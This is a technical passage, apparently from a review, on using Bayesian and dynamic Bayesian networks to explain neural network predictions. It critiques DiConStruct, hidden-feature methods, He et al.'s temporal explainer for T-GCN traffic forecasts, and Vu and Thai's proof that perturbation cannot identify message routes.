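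An arrow in this graph is part of a calculation, and reading it as a cause requires two assumptions. First, the $u$ values must be independent of each other, because dependence would suggest a common cause missing from the graph. An optional term in the training objective encourages this independence. Second, the concepts must be complete, meaning they contain everything the explained model's score depends on.

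Moreira, Bono and colleagues tested DiConStruct on a model that recognises warblers in bird photographs and on models that detect fraud in an online retailer's transactions. They trained 2,400 explainers across all the graphs and settings. The table gives test results for the neural networks on both tasks. Fidelity is 100% minus the average difference between the explainer's score and the explained model's score.

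| Explainer | Birds: fidelity | Birds: concept accuracy | Fraud: fidelity | Fraud: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, fixed strengths | 94.3% | 75.4% | 96.6% | 82.6% |
| DiConStruct, varying strengths | 98.8% | 75.1% | 99.3% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 93.9% | 75.5% | 96.2% | 82.6% |
| Neural network without concepts | 96.3% | – | 97.9% | – |

Like DiConStruct, a concept bottleneck predicts the concepts first and then the score from them, but it has no arrows between concepts. DiConStruct with fixed strengths does about as well as a concept bottleneck. The version with varying strengths appears to do much better, but it receives the score it is supposed to reproduce as an input, as Moreira, Bono and colleagues point out. Its high fidelity is therefore not evidence that the concepts are complete, because the strengths could adjust to produce the right score even if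 an important concept were missing.

The fixed version is a fairer test, but its fidelity is less impressive than it looks. Only 12.6% of the birds are warblers, so if the explained model's scores were close to the true labels, an explainer that always returned zero would reach about 87% fidelity. The neural network without concepts also beats the fixed version by two points on the birds, perhaps partly because it uses information that the concepts don't contain.

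Neither fidelity nor concept accuracy tests the arrows between concepts. A graph with wrong arrows can still predict each concept well, because the $u$ values come from the whole input and can compensate for the errors. One published explanation for the fraud data has arrows between concepts such as "Suspicious Device" and "Good Customer History", but the results don't show whether those arrows are right.

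DiConStruct measures how much a concept matters by setting it to present and then to absent, and adding the two absolute changes in the score. Moreira, Bono and colleagues call this the total effect, but they describe leaving all other concepts unchanged. If the other concepts do stay unchanged, the arrows between concepts would not affect the attribution, and a concept that affects the score only through another concept would get an attribution of zero.

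### Intervening on hidden features

If a user has full access to the explained model, the Bayesian network's variables can come from inside the model. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) does this for image classifiers. A single neuron is rarely meaningful, so Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg trained autoencoders at several layers. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from it. They trained these to preserve the classifier's output and to produce codes made of a few smooth patches, which people might be able to recognise.

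The experiment then resembles PGM-Explainer's, with hidden features in place of nodes. For each image, Harradon and colleagues set each coded feature to zero with probability 0.1, let the classifier continue from the reconstructed layer, and recorded the values of the later features and the output. They averaged each feature over the image, divided the averages into two bins, and fitted the probability tables of a Bayesian network. They drew an arrow from every feature in one layer to every feature in the next, instead of learning which arrows to include.

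Altering codes rather than raw neurons may also keep the altered states realistic, because the autoencoder has learned how activations vary together. Changing a raw neuron could produce a combination of activations that no image would cause. However, setting a whole feature to zero may still take the code outside the range the autoencoder learned in training.

Harradon and colleagues rank the features by their expected causal effect on an outcome $y$:

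$$\sum_{x} P(x \mid Z)\,\bigl[P(y \mid do(x), Z') - P(y \mid Z')\bigr].$$

The notation $do(x)$ means that someone sets the feature to $x$, $Z$ is everything observed, and $Z'$ is the part of $Z$ that doesn't lie downstream of the feature. We can apply this to the toy model, where perturbing A, or B and C together, flips the prediction, and each input is perturbed with probability 0.2. Suppose that the prediction flipped. The probability that A was perturbed is then 0.862. Perturbing A raises the probability of a flip from 0.232 to 1, and leaving it alone lowers it to 0.04. The expected effect of A is

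$$0.862\times 0.768 - 0.138\times 0.192 = 0.64.$$

The same calculation gives 0.018 for B and for C, and 0 for D. The ranking is right, but the scores make B and C look almost irrelevant when together they are as decisive as A. Because the measure reduces the network to one score per variable, it has the same weakness as additive explanations.

For a pedestrian detector, the strongest hidden feature had an expected effect of 0.175. A feature that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues infer that visible feet may matter little to the detector. They named these features by looking at images with similar codes, so "feet" is their interpretation. They report no test of whether the Bayesian network predicts the results of new interventions, although their procedure could have supplied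 the data.

### Hidden features without interventions

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*, build a similar network without altering anything. They run a data set through the explained model, summarise each layer's activations with a few linear combinations of neurons, and divide each of these hidden features into intervals. Each feature again has an arrow to every feature in the next layer. They fill the probability tables by counting how often each interval occurs, given the intervals in the previous layer.

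These tables describe how the model behaves on that data set. For example, a user could ask which hidden features usually accompany the digit 7. Berthier and colleagues also propose using the network as a monitor that would raise an alarm if an input had probability zero or if the probabilities shifted after deployment.

The size of the tables limits this approach. Five features with six intervals each have 7,776 possible combinations, and the table for each feature in the next layer needs a row for every combination. The standard training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images, or fewer than eight per row on average. Many rows would be empty, so an ordinary new image could easily have a combination that no training image has, and the monitor would report it as an outlier.

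Berthier and colleagues evaluated using a Bayesian network to generate test images for two digit classifiers. Their program looks for an interval that the existing tests rarely reach and tries to alter an image so that the classifier's activations fall into it. In 360 runs of up to 100 attempts each, between 10% and 60% of attempts produced a new test. Some of the new images were adversarial examples, meaning that the classifier changed its answer although the image had barely changed. The Bayesian network is therefore useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses, but these results don't show whether it explains predictions correctly.

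Each layer of these classifiers receives its input from the complete layer before it, so layered arrows between only a few extracted features can miss dependencies. Suppose a layer has two important neurons and the extraction keeps only one. If two features in the next layer both respond to the missing neuron, they will vary together even when the kept one is known. The Bayesian network has no arrow between them, so it wrongly implies that they are independent given the kept neuron. Harradon and colleagues' network has the same weakness despite their random interventions, because averaging each feature over the image and reducing it to two bins discards information that later layers may use.

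A practical way to check the network is to test how well it predicts the explained model's output. In *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (2023), Alshareef used such a network as a classifier and judged it a decent approximation of the original model. Perturbing different hidden features changed the network's accuracy by different amounts. This is consistent with her earlier paper with Berthier and others, *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (2022), which scores a feature's importance by how much the network's probabilities change when the input data shift. However, she perturbed the features in the Bayesian network, so confirming that they matter to the explained model would require perturbing them in that model.

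## One network per time step

A traffic model may rely on different roads at different times of day, so He and colleagues fit a separate Bayesian network to each prediction of a temporal graph neural network (TGNN). They then look for networks that fit well for hours at a time.

### Holding the past fixed

He et al. reject the idea of treating a TGNN's whole input sequence as a single table of features and running PGM-Explainer on it, because this would take too much computation and ignore how the time steps depend on each other. For a road with ten relevant neighbours and a model that looks back over twelve steps, the perturbation data would need 132 columns.

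They use the recurrent form of the model instead, in which everything before the last step reaches the prediction through the hidden state $H$. If $H$ stays constant, what remains is an ordinary GNN with a single snapshot as its input:

$$Y=\bar\Phi_{H_{t+T-1}}(G;\,X_{t+T-1}).$$

For each input sequence, the explainer runs the model on the recorded data for every step except the last and saves the resulting hidden state. It then applies PGM-Explainer to the last snapshot, using that same hidden state in every query.

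This requires only black-box access to the model, because feeding it the real past followed by an altered last snapshot gives the same result as setting the hidden state directly. The output is one table $\mathcal{D}_t$ and one network $\mathcal{B}_t$ for every time step.

### Scoring a network over a window

A day of quarter-hour forecasts produces dozens of networks, some of which differ only by chance. He and colleagues prefer networks that can represent many snapshots, so they score each $\mathcal{B}_t$ on the tables of other time steps as well as its own. They call the average BIC score over a window the Temporal BIC. To see how much the arrows contribute, they subtract the score of $\mathcal{B}_0$, a network with the same variables but no arrows. For a window from $t_s$ to $t_e$, this gives

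$$F(\mathcal{B})=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\bigl[\mathrm{BIC}(\mathcal{B}:\mathcal{D}_t)-\mathrm{BIC}(\mathcal{B}_0:\mathcal{D}_t)\bigr].$$

A network is "interesting" on a window if $F$ exceeds a chosen threshold. It is also "dominant" if no larger window containing this one has an interesting network.

An average can hide a snapshot where the network fits badly. Take three snapshots with 1,000 queries each and a perturbation probability of 0.2. In snapshots 1 and 2, the explained model behaves like the toy model, so its prediction flips if the explainer perturbs A, or both B and C. In snapshot 3, the prediction flips exactly when the explainer perturbs D. This produces two candidate networks. If the tables match the true probabilities, their gains over the network without arrows are:

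| Network | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows from A, B and C into T | 517.5 | 517.5 | −24.2 | 336.9 |
| Arrow from D into T | −3.5 | −3.5 | 496.9 | 163.3 |

With a threshold of 300, the first network passes for the whole window and becomes the explanation of all three predictions. In snapshot 3, it fits worse than a network with no arrows and omits D, the only input that mattered there. He et al. plot the gains of three networks over the day, so a reader could notice such a misfit, but their search doesn't check for it. Requiring a positive gain in every snapshot would have ruled this network out.

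The average also hides changes in the probability tables, because the BIC score refits the tables to each snapshot. Suppose B and C must act together to flip the prediction at eight o'clock, but either can flip it alone at nine. A network with arrows from B and C into T fits both hours well, but it has a different probability table for each hour, and only those tables show how the inputs combine.

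### Searching the windows

The program starts with the longest window and tests every candidate on it. If a candidate passes, the program keeps it and discards all the windows inside that window. Otherwise, it moves on to the two windows formed by dropping either the first or the last step.

In the example, a threshold of 350 gives the right answer. The first network passes on snapshots 1 and 2, and the second passes on snapshot 3 alone. Neither passes on all three snapshots, or on snapshots 2 and 3, where both average about 247. He and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A high threshold gives stronger patterns over shorter windows, while a low one gives longer windows that may contain redundant networks.

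Another weakness of their pseudocode is that it stops at the first candidate that passes instead of choosing the best. With a threshold of 150, both networks pass on the full window. If the snapshot that depends on D came first in the day and the program tested the candidates in time order, it would report the arrow from D for all three snapshots, although the other network has twice the average gain.

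A day of 96 snapshots has 4,656 windows, so testing every candidate on every window takes about 447,000 averages. The top-down search needs at most 96 averages if a network passes for the whole day, but it has to test every window if no network passes on any of them. The saving matters little because fitting the networks took 22 minutes with either search, and the averages are quick to calculate. There are only 9,216 individual gains, and once a program has stored them as running totals, each average takes one subtraction and one division.

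### Taxi speeds in Shenzhen

He and colleagues tried the method on T-GCN (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2018), a traffic forecasting model. At each time step, T-GCN applies two graph convolution layers to the current road speeds and passes the result to a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent network that controls how much of its old state to keep. The data are taxi speeds on 156 major roads in Shenzhen's Luohu District in January 2015, averaged over 15-minute intervals. He and colleagues trained the model on 60% of the data and explained its forecasts for the 96 time steps of one test day.

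They used 1,000 queries per step, a perturbation probability of 0.2, and a threshold of 0.01 for counting a forecast as changed. They used validation data to set the score threshold at 1,400. The model's accuracy was 0.71, defined as one minus the size of the errors relative to the size of the speeds, not as the share of correct forecasts.

Each explained road had about ten neighbours within two steps. For the first road, the search found three dominant networks, covering the hours 3 to 4, 6 to 8 and 19 to 23. Three neighbouring roads influenced the forecast in the early morning, compared with almost all the neighbours in the evening. For a second road, the network for 8 to 10 had many more arrows than the one for 21 to 23. He and colleagues suggest that the dense networks may belong to busy periods and the sparse ones to quieter traffic.

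They offer this only as a hypothesis, although they had the recorded speeds to test it. They also don't report whether the influential roads lay upstream or downstream. The case study therefore doesn't show whether the model learned that influence reverses in a jam. That reversal was one of their reasons for wanting explanations that change over time.

The dense evening networks might have other causes. If a perturbed road gets the average speed of all roads, as in Vu and Thai's description of PGM-Explainer, the size of the perturbation varies with the traffic. When the average is 20 km/h, a speed of 22 km/h barely changes, while a speed of 5 km/h on a jammed road quadruples. More forecasts may change at rush hour simply because the perturbations are larger. Perturbations can also be large at night. Zhao and colleagues mention that a road without taxis has a recorded speed of zero, so replacing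 that value can change it a lot, although the zero gives no information about traffic.

The score threshold adds to the uncertainty because $F$ counts the arrows into every road, not just the target. With 1,000 queries, arrows into the target can add at most about 1,194 points, because the bit that records whether the explainer perturbed the target has an entropy of 0.500 at this perturbation probability, and the bit that records whether its forecast changed has at most 0.693. Any network that scores above 1,400 must therefore also have arrows into other roads, and a network could pass without any arrow into or out of the target. A high score is partly evidence about how the neighbours' forecasts change together.

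He and colleagues also misread the score of the network without arrows. It was high around 3 to 4 and 11 to 12, which they took to mean that the target and its neighbours were more likely to be independent. But this score depends on how much each column varies, not on whether the columns vary together. If two forecasts never change, their columns contribute a log-likelihood of 0. If each changes half the time, independently of the other, they contribute −1,386. The forecasts are independent in both cases. One of the dominant networks also covers 3 to 4, so adding arrows improved the fit by more than 1,400 points in hours when He and colleagues thought independence was more likely.

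This is a case study of one model on one day, with no ground truth or another explainer to compare against. It shows that the procedure can produce different networks for different hours, but provides no evidence that those networks identify the right roads.

### Influence that arrives through the past

Because the hidden state is fixed, the explainer can't detect any influence that reached the prediction through it. Zhao and colleagues' equation for the recurrent unit shows how large this influence can be:

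$$h_t=u_t * h_{t-1}+(1-u_t) * c_t.$$

The new state $h_t$ is a weighted average of the old state and new content $c_t$, which depends on the current speeds. Suppose the old state's weight $u_t$ stays at 0.8, the forecast equals $h_t$, and perturbing a neighbouring road shifts $c_t$ by 0.04. If the explainer perturbs only the last snapshot, the forecast moves by 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the table records no change. Perturbing the road in each of the last four snapshots would move the forecast by 0.024, and the table would record a change. With only the last snapshot perturbed, the explanation network would therefore omit a road that steadily affects the forecast.

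T-GCN seems to depend heavily on this route. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, Zhao and colleagues report the following accuracies on the Shenzhen data:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| T-GCN | 0.731 |
| Recurrent unit without the road graph | 0.718 |
| Historical average | 0.681 |
| Graph convolution without the recurrent unit | 0.643 |

Removing the road graph lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, while removing the recurrent unit lowers it by almost nine and leaves the model less accurate than a historical average. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, because the root-mean-square errors in the same results should be proportional to one minus the accuracy and aren't. But by both measures, removing the recurrent unit does more harm. The explanations by He and colleagues cover only how the latest speeds spread through the graph, which may be a small part of what makes the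 forecasts accurate.

Fixing the past shows which current readings matter given everything that has already happened, which might be what a traffic controller needs when deciding which sensor to check right now. He and colleagues describe the hidden state as a configuration that determines how the parts of the graph work together. A road missing from the network may still have influenced the forecast.

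Black-box access doesn't force this restriction. Vu and Thai, in *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, consider explainers that may perturb nodes at every time step. Hanano and Harada, in IEICE's *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025), object that methods like He and colleagues' don't take sufficient account of time intervals. Their own method hides one edge of the graph at two consecutive steps, which changes the hidden state passed between them. The interval's importance is the resulting rise in error minus the rises from hiding the edge at each step separately. If hiding the edge at both steps raises the error by 9, and hiding it at each step separately raises it by 2 and 3, the importance is 4. However, they appear to retrain the model for each hidden edge, so the result describes how useful the edge was for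 learning and doesn't explain a prediction by one fixed model.

Explainers for event-based TGNNs, which process time-stamped events instead of regular snapshots, have a similar gap. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) argue that two existing methods concentrate on the final stages of the model and overlook how its memory develops, although long-range dependence usually arises there. They instead trace relevance back through the whole model, and report better results than one of those methods on tests that include synthetic data with known explanations. Their approach needs the model's weights, so an explainer with only black-box access can't use it.

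### No arrows between time steps

The explainer's networks also lack arrows from one time step to the next. If a jam on one road at 8:00 slows another road at 8:15, He and colleagues' method can at most produce a network for each time. If the same network fit both times, it would show that the same roads were connected at both times, but not that the first jam affected the later forecast.

Nobody could add the missing arrow afterwards from the same data. The explainer draws its perturbations separately for each step, so row 17 of the 8:00 table has no connection with row 17 of the 8:15 table. Estimating an effect across time would require perturbing a road at 8:00 and recording the forecast made at 8:15 in the same query. A dynamic Bayesian network can include that arrow, but He and colleagues' method produces only a series of static networks.

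## Linking time steps with a two-timeslice network

A dynamic Bayesian network has the arrows between time steps that He and colleagues' snapshot networks lack. Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, builds one from two parts. An ordinary Bayesian network describes the variables at the first step. A two-timeslice Bayesian network (2TBN) describes each later step, where a variable's parents may belong to the same step or the one before. With $Z_t^i$ as variable $i$ at step $t$, the joint distribution of $N$ variables over $T$ steps is

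$$P(Z_{1:T})=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P_1(Z_1^i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Z_1^i))\;\prod_{t=2}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{N}P_{\to}(Z_t^i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Z_t^i)).$$

The network is called "dynamic" because it describes a changing system, although its arrows stay the same. Vu and Thai use the name 2TBN for both parts together.

Three roads in a row, u, v and w, are each either jammed or free in each 15-minute time step. At the first step, the arrows are u → v → w. At later steps, each road's state depends on its own previous state. The state of v also depends on the current state of u, because a queue can spread between them within one step, and the state of w also depends on the previous state of v. The first step needs five parameters (one for u and two each for v and w), and the transition needs ten (two for u and four each for v and w).

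To unroll this network over four steps, write out all 12 variables and use the transition three times:

$$P(Z_{1:4})=P_1(Z_1)\,P_{\to}(Z_2\mid Z_1)\,P_{\to}(Z_3\mid Z_2)\,P_{\to}(Z_4\mid Z_3).$$

An unrestricted joint distribution over 12 binary variables needs $2^{12}-1 = 4{,}095$ free numbers. The unrolled network needs only 15, because all three transitions share the same tables.

| Free numbers | Four steps | Twelve steps |
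|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted joint distribution | 4,095 | 69 billion |
| A different transition for each step | 35 | 115 |
| The same transition for every step | 15 | 15 |

The unrolled graph obeys the usual rules of d-separation. A jam on u at step 1 can affect w at step 2 through v. But once we know the state of all three roads at step 2, also knowing their states at step 1 doesn't improve our predictions for steps 3 and 4.

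### Recurrent models that break the assumptions

The small number of parameters depends on three assumptions that common recurrent models can violate: each step depends only on the previous one, the transition is the same at every step, and the arrows within a step don't form a cycle.

A two-timeslice network assumes that the variables at one time step contain all the past information that affects the next. An LSTM, a recurrent network often used for long sequences, can break this assumption if the variables include only its hidden state. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* describes each LSTM step as receiving both a hidden state and a cell state from the step before. A gate in the LSTM can set the hidden state to zero at 8:00 while the cell state still stores information about a traffic jam from 7:45. If the gate opens at 8:15, the jam affects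 the forecast even though it didn't appear in the 8:00 variables.

Including the cell state in the variables solves this problem. More generally, Vu and Thai note that redefining the variables can turn a system with a longer memory into a 2TBN. For example, if a binary variable depends on its last two values, we can combine its current and previous values into one variable with four possible values. If it depends on its last ten values, the combined variable needs 1,024 possible values.

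The T-GCN model from the previous section passes only one kind of state between time steps, but rounding that state can still break the Markov assumption. Suppose the hidden state shrinks by a fifth at each step and the Bayesian network records only whether it exceeds 0.5. States of 0.6 and 0.9 then look the same, but at the next step they become 0.48 and 0.72, which fall on different sides of the threshold. Earlier values would help tell them apart.

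The second assumption fails for EvolveGCN, which *Online Algorithm for Node Feature Forecasting in Temporal Graphs* (2024) cites as a model that updates a GNN's parameters over time. It also fails for the forecaster in *Temporal Graph Learning Recurrent Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2024), which uses a different road graph at each time step. Such models need a separate transition for each step.

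A model with fixed weights can still respond differently from hour to hour, as T-GCN can because the value of its gate depends on the traffic. If the gate keeps 80% of the old state at 8:00 but only 20% at noon, the same change to that state has four times as much effect at 8:00 as at noon. A Bayesian network that records only perturbations and responses omits the traffic speeds, so it would need a different transition for each hour.

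T-GCN also violates the third assumption if one variable stands for everything a road sends during a step. What u sends in the second graph layer depends on what v sent in the first, and vice versa, so drawing both influences as arrows creates a cycle. Using a separate variable for each layer removes the cycle but doubles the size of the network.

### The Transparent Model

Vu and Thai use 2TBNs to describe what happens inside a TGNN. Their variable $V_i^t$ stands for everything node $i$ sends at step $t$, including its messages to neighbours in every layer, the hidden state it passes to the next step, and its output.

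In one of their constructions, a two-layer TGNN runs on three nodes in a row, 1 – 2 – 3. Its task is to report at node 1 the largest positive reading that node 3 has had so far. Node 1 sends no messages to its neighbour, while the other two send the following at each step:

| | Node 2 sends | Node 3 sends |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Node 2's reading | Node 3's reading |
| Layer 2 | Node 3's reading | Node 2's reading |

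Node 1 therefore receives node 3's reading in the second layer and keeps the larger of that reading and its stored maximum. If node 3's readings are 5 and then 3, node 1 outputs 5 both times.

The Bayesian network for this TGNN has three arrows. The arrow from $V_1^{t-1}$ to $V_1^t$ represents the stored maximum. Another connects $V_2^t$ and $V_3^t$, and the third goes from $V_2^t$ to $V_1^t$.

Vu and Thai call a dynamic Bayesian network the Transparent Model of a TGNN if it meets two conditions. Every independence it implies must agree with the messages inside the TGNN, and it must be minimal, with no unnecessary arrows. The Existence assumption is that the explained model has a Transparent Model for the inputs considered.

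The restriction to certain inputs matters in the paper's own constructions, which keep a node silent by subtracting a constant from its message and replacing any negative result with zero. If the constant is 100, a reading of 60 produces no message, but a reading of 130 produces a message of 30, and the Bayesian network may then need another arrow.

Vu and Thai warn that a correct explanation of this kind is not guaranteed to exist for an arbitrary model. But their two conditions are fairly easy to satisfy. Suppose that each variable includes the whole hidden state and that the inputs at different steps are independent. A 2TBN with every arrow it can have without a cycle implies only that each step depends on the past through the previous step, which is true under these assumptions. We can then delete arrows one at a time, as long as no deletion introduces a false independence. The network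 is minimal when no more arrows can be deleted this way.

According to *The Computational Power of Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2016), a network with two time slices can perform any computation that a computer can, provided that its variables are continuous and their distributions combine linear and step functions. Expressive power therefore isn't the obstacle either. Whether an explained model has only one Transparent Model is a harder question.

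### More than one minimal network

The three-node example has at least two networks with the fewest possible arrows. Nodes 2 and 3 each send both readings during a step, so $V_2^t$ and $V_3^t$ contain the same information, and either can be the parent of $V_1^t$. If we replace the arrow from $V_2^t$ to $V_1^t$ with one from $V_3^t$, the network still has three arrows and implies no false independence. Vu and Thai prove that at least three arrows are needed, but they don't rule out a different set of three.

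Their version is easier to defend, because node 3 has no edge to node 1, so its reading has to pass through node 2. Requiring arrows to follow the edges of the input graph would settle this case, but the definition of a Transparent Model doesn't include that requirement. The definition also doesn't settle the direction of the arrow between $V_2^t$ and $V_3^t$, since each node sends the other a message in both layers.

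The meaning of "independence" is also unclear here. For a fixed input, a deterministic model always sends the same messages. Constants are independent of everything, so the minimal network would have no arrows. The messages can depend on each other only if the inputs vary, and the distribution of the inputs determines which messages do. Vu and Thai don't specify that distribution.

Their networks make sense if the readings are independent across nodes and time steps. In real traffic, a jam at 8:00 often lasts until 8:15, so node 3's messages at the two times are dependent even though the node stores nothing. The three-arrow network wrongly implies that they are independent. Adding an arrow from $V_3^{t-1}$ to $V_3^t$ would fix this, but it would describe the traffic rather than the TGNN.

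Vu and Thai derived these networks from the constants they had built into their TGNNs, rather than learning them from queries, and used them in proofs about what perturbation can't reveal. A black-box explainer has no access to the messages, so it can't collect data on these variables.

### Learning a transition from queries

An explainer could instead learn a 2TBN over perturbations and responses. No published method seems to do this for recurrent networks or forecasting models, though this is less certain for agents. The most similar methods produce state machines. *MEME* (2020) groups a recurrent network's hidden states into concepts and learns the transitions between them, which requires access to those states. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020) cites work by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav that extracts automata from recurrent networks using queries and counterexamples.

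To learn a 2TBN, the explainer would have to perturb inputs at separate times, as Vu and Thai also suggest. For example, a temporal version of the toy model flips its forecast if the explainer perturbs either A at the current step or both B at the previous step and C at the current one.

| What the explainer perturbs | What it can find |
|---|---|
| Inputs at the current step only | A flips the forecast, and B and C look irrelevant |
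| Each chosen input at every step | A flips it, and so do B and C together, but the timing is unknown |
| Each input at each step separately | A flips it now, and so does B one step earlier together with C now |

This takes many more queries. A perturbation probability of 0.2 replaces 2.2 readings per query on average in a single snapshot, but it would replace about 26 of the 132 readings in the previous section's twelve-step window. To keep the average at 2.2 over the whole window, the explainer would have to lower the probability to 1/60.

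The same-transition assumption makes up for some of this loss. If the explainer records a forecast at every step, each query gives 11 pairs of adjacent steps, which can all be pooled in one table. A thousand queries produce 11,000 rows. But B and C flip the forecast without A in only about three of these rows, compared with 32 of 1,000 in the original toy model. The explainer would need more than 10,000 queries to get 32 such rows.

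It would then need a program to learn the arrows. Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, learn arrows within and between time steps together. With one previous step, their model is

$$x_t = x_tW + x_{t-1}A + z_t,$$

where $W$ contains the weights of arrows within a step, $A$ contains those between steps, and $z_t$ is random error. The program minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Arrows between steps only go forward in time, so it has to prevent cycles only in $W$. With $d$ variables, it does this by requiring

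$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(e^{W\circ W}\bigr)-d=0.$$

The term $W\circ W$ squares each weight so that positive and negative weights can't cancel, and the exponential adds up loops of every length. For two variables with arrows of weight 1 in both directions, the left side is 1.09, and removing either arrow makes it zero.

On simulated data with 500 samples, DYNOTEARS recovered nearly all the right arrows and few false ones. However, Pamfil and colleagues generated those data from the linear model the method assumes. On a gene-expression benchmark, DYNOTEARS had a 0.664 probability of ranking a true link above a false one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

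Perturbation data could cause further trouble. Suppose we apply DYNOTEARS to the temporal toy model with a perturbation probability of 0.2 and forbid arrows out of the forecast. With a penalty of 0.05, which Pamfil and colleagues use in one illustration, an input gets an arrow only if its covariance with the flip exceeds 0.05. The covariance for B and C is 0.0256, so the program would keep A and drop B and C. If we first rescale every column to a variance of 1, the covariance for B and C rises to 0.15 and the program would keep them. Pamfil and colleagues normalised stock returns for a similar reason.

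Even with the right arrows, a linear model gives B and C one weight each, so it can't represent an effect that requires both. The explainer would have to fit a probability table to the selected parents afterwards. Pamfil and colleagues mention that a logistic loss could handle binary data and that neural networks could represent non-linear effects.

The conditions under which DYNOTEARS can identify the arrows within a step also require independent random errors, which a deterministic model doesn't have. This doesn't matter for arrows between perturbations and responses, because the explainer chose the perturbations, so the influence must run from them to the responses. But when two nodes' forecasts change at the same step, the direction of the arrow between them is uncertain.

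*GDBN* (Sun and Xie, 2023) uses a graph neural network to learn non-linear effects, but its assumptions suit perturbation data even less. It assumes there are no effects within a step, so the program would miss A unless the explainer recorded each forecast as belonging to the next step. It also assumes that every series influences its own next value, which is false for perturbations drawn independently at each step. Finally, it assumes there are no hidden common causes, although a recurrent model's hidden state can affect several forecasts in a row.

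PGM-Explainer's learning procedure may be a better starting point. It already fits probability tables, and Murphy describes learning dynamic Bayesian networks as a simple extension of learning static ones. The main changes would be to add columns for the previous step and to forbid arrows that go backwards in time or from responses to perturbations.

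## What perturbing the input cannot reveal

Extra columns for earlier time steps would give an explainer more evidence, but it would still consist only of inputs and outputs. Vu and Thai prove that such evidence can't settle some questions about a temporal graph neural network (TGNN), no matter how many queries the explainer makes or how well it analyses them. Their argument, which they call the Unidentifiable Proof, covers explainers that alter node features, remove edges, or do both.

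### The argument step by step

Let $g$ be any algorithm that produces an explanation from a model's responses to a fixed set of allowed perturbations. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two explained models, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, each have a Transparent Model, the minimal network that agrees with the messages inside the explained model.
2. These two Transparent Models are different.
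3. $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ respond identically to every allowed perturbation.
4. Therefore $g$ receives the same evidence about both and returns the same explanation for both. This explanation can match at most one of the Transparent Models, so $g$ is wrong about at least one of the explained models.

The first premise is the Existence assumption. With $S$ as the set of inputs considered and $\mathcal{I}$ for the Transparent Model, Vu and Thai write the other conditions as

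$$g(\Phi_1(X)) = g(\Phi_2(X)) \;\text{ for all } g \text{ and all } X\in S, \qquad \mathcal{I}(\Phi_1(X))\neq \mathcal{I}(\Phi_2(X)) \;\text{ for some } X\in S.$$

So $g$ also can't recover anything that distinguishes the two Transparent Models. An explainer could still report that either network may be right, because the argument only rules out reliably choosing the right one. But most explainers return a single answer.

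Finding two models that meet these conditions is the hard part. Vu and Thai build a pair of small TGNNs for each kind of perturbation.

### Two routes around a square

In the construction for feature perturbation, four nodes form a square. Node 1 has edges to nodes 2 and 4, but not to node 3 in the opposite corner. At node 1, a two-layer TGNN must output the largest positive reading that node 3 has had so far, and at the other nodes it must output zero. Node 3's reading can reach node 1 through node 2 or node 4, which gives two possible models, Route 2 and Route 4.

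The constant that each node subtracts from its messages acts as a threshold and determines the route. A threshold of 0 lets every positive value through, while a threshold of $K$ blocks any value up to $K$. With $K = 10$, the thresholds are:

| Model | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Route 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose node 3 reads 3 at the first time step and 5 at the second. Route 2 then works as follows:

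1. In the first layer, node 3 sends 3 to nodes 2 and 4.
2. In the second layer, node 2 passes the 3 on to node 1. Node 4 holds a 3 as well, but 3 − 10 is negative, so it sends 0.
3. Node 1 compares the 3 with its stored maximum, which is still 0. It stores and outputs 3.
4. At the next time step, the 5 takes the same route, and node 1 outputs 5.

For the comparison, the network needs to calculate a maximum from weighted sums and from functions that replace negative values with zero. If $a$ is the value that arrives and $m$ is the stored one, it uses

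$$\max(a,m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(a+m+|a-m|\bigr).$$

This gives (3 + 0 + 3)/2 = 3 at the first step and (5 + 3 + 2)/2 = 5 at the second. Node 2's own reading also reaches node 1 in the first layer, but the second layer overwrites it.

In Route 4, nodes 2 and 4 swap roles, and node 1 again outputs 3 and then 5. The two models agree for all readings up to 10, but one Transparent Model connects node 1 with node 2 and the other connects it with node 4. An explainer that only changes readings within this range can't determine which route the message took.

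Vu and Thai point out that every such explainer has to treat nodes 2 and 4 alike. If it includes both, it adds an idle node, and if it omits both, it misses the relay. PGM-Explainer would omit both, since altering their features never changes node 1's prediction. Its network would correctly show that the prediction depends on node 3, but not the route from node 3 to node 1.

The bound matters because readings above it can reveal the route. If node 2 reads 13 and the others read 0, Route 2 outputs 6 at nodes 2 and 4, while Route 4 outputs 0 there. An explainer that records every node's prediction would record this difference. Node 1's output would not reveal the route, because nodes 2 and 4 receive identical messages from their shared neighbours. If node 3 reads 12, for example, node 1 outputs 14 in both models, 12 from one neighbour and 2 from the other. PGM-Explainer with mean replacement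 never exceeds the bound on its own, because the mean of several readings can't exceed the largest of them.

### A contributing node that edge removal misses

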